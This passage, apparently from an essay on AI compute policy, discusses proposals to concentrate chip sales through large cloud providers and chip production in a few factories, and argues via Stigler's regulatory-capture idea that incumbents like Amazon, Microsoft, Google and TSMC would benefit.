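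Some of Barnett's other recommendations would favor existing suppliers. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large cloud providers instead, because fewer, larger data centers would be easier for officials to track. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would gain customers. He also wants to keep advanced chip production concentrated in a few factories, which would protect TSMC from new competitors.

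Stigler would have expected both groups to welcome such rules, and they might accept a growth cap more readily if it came with them. Smaller cloud companies and chip buyers would face higher prices and fewer choices. The favored firms would also become larger and harder to replace, so the government might find it harder to overrule them the next time it wanted a stricter limit.
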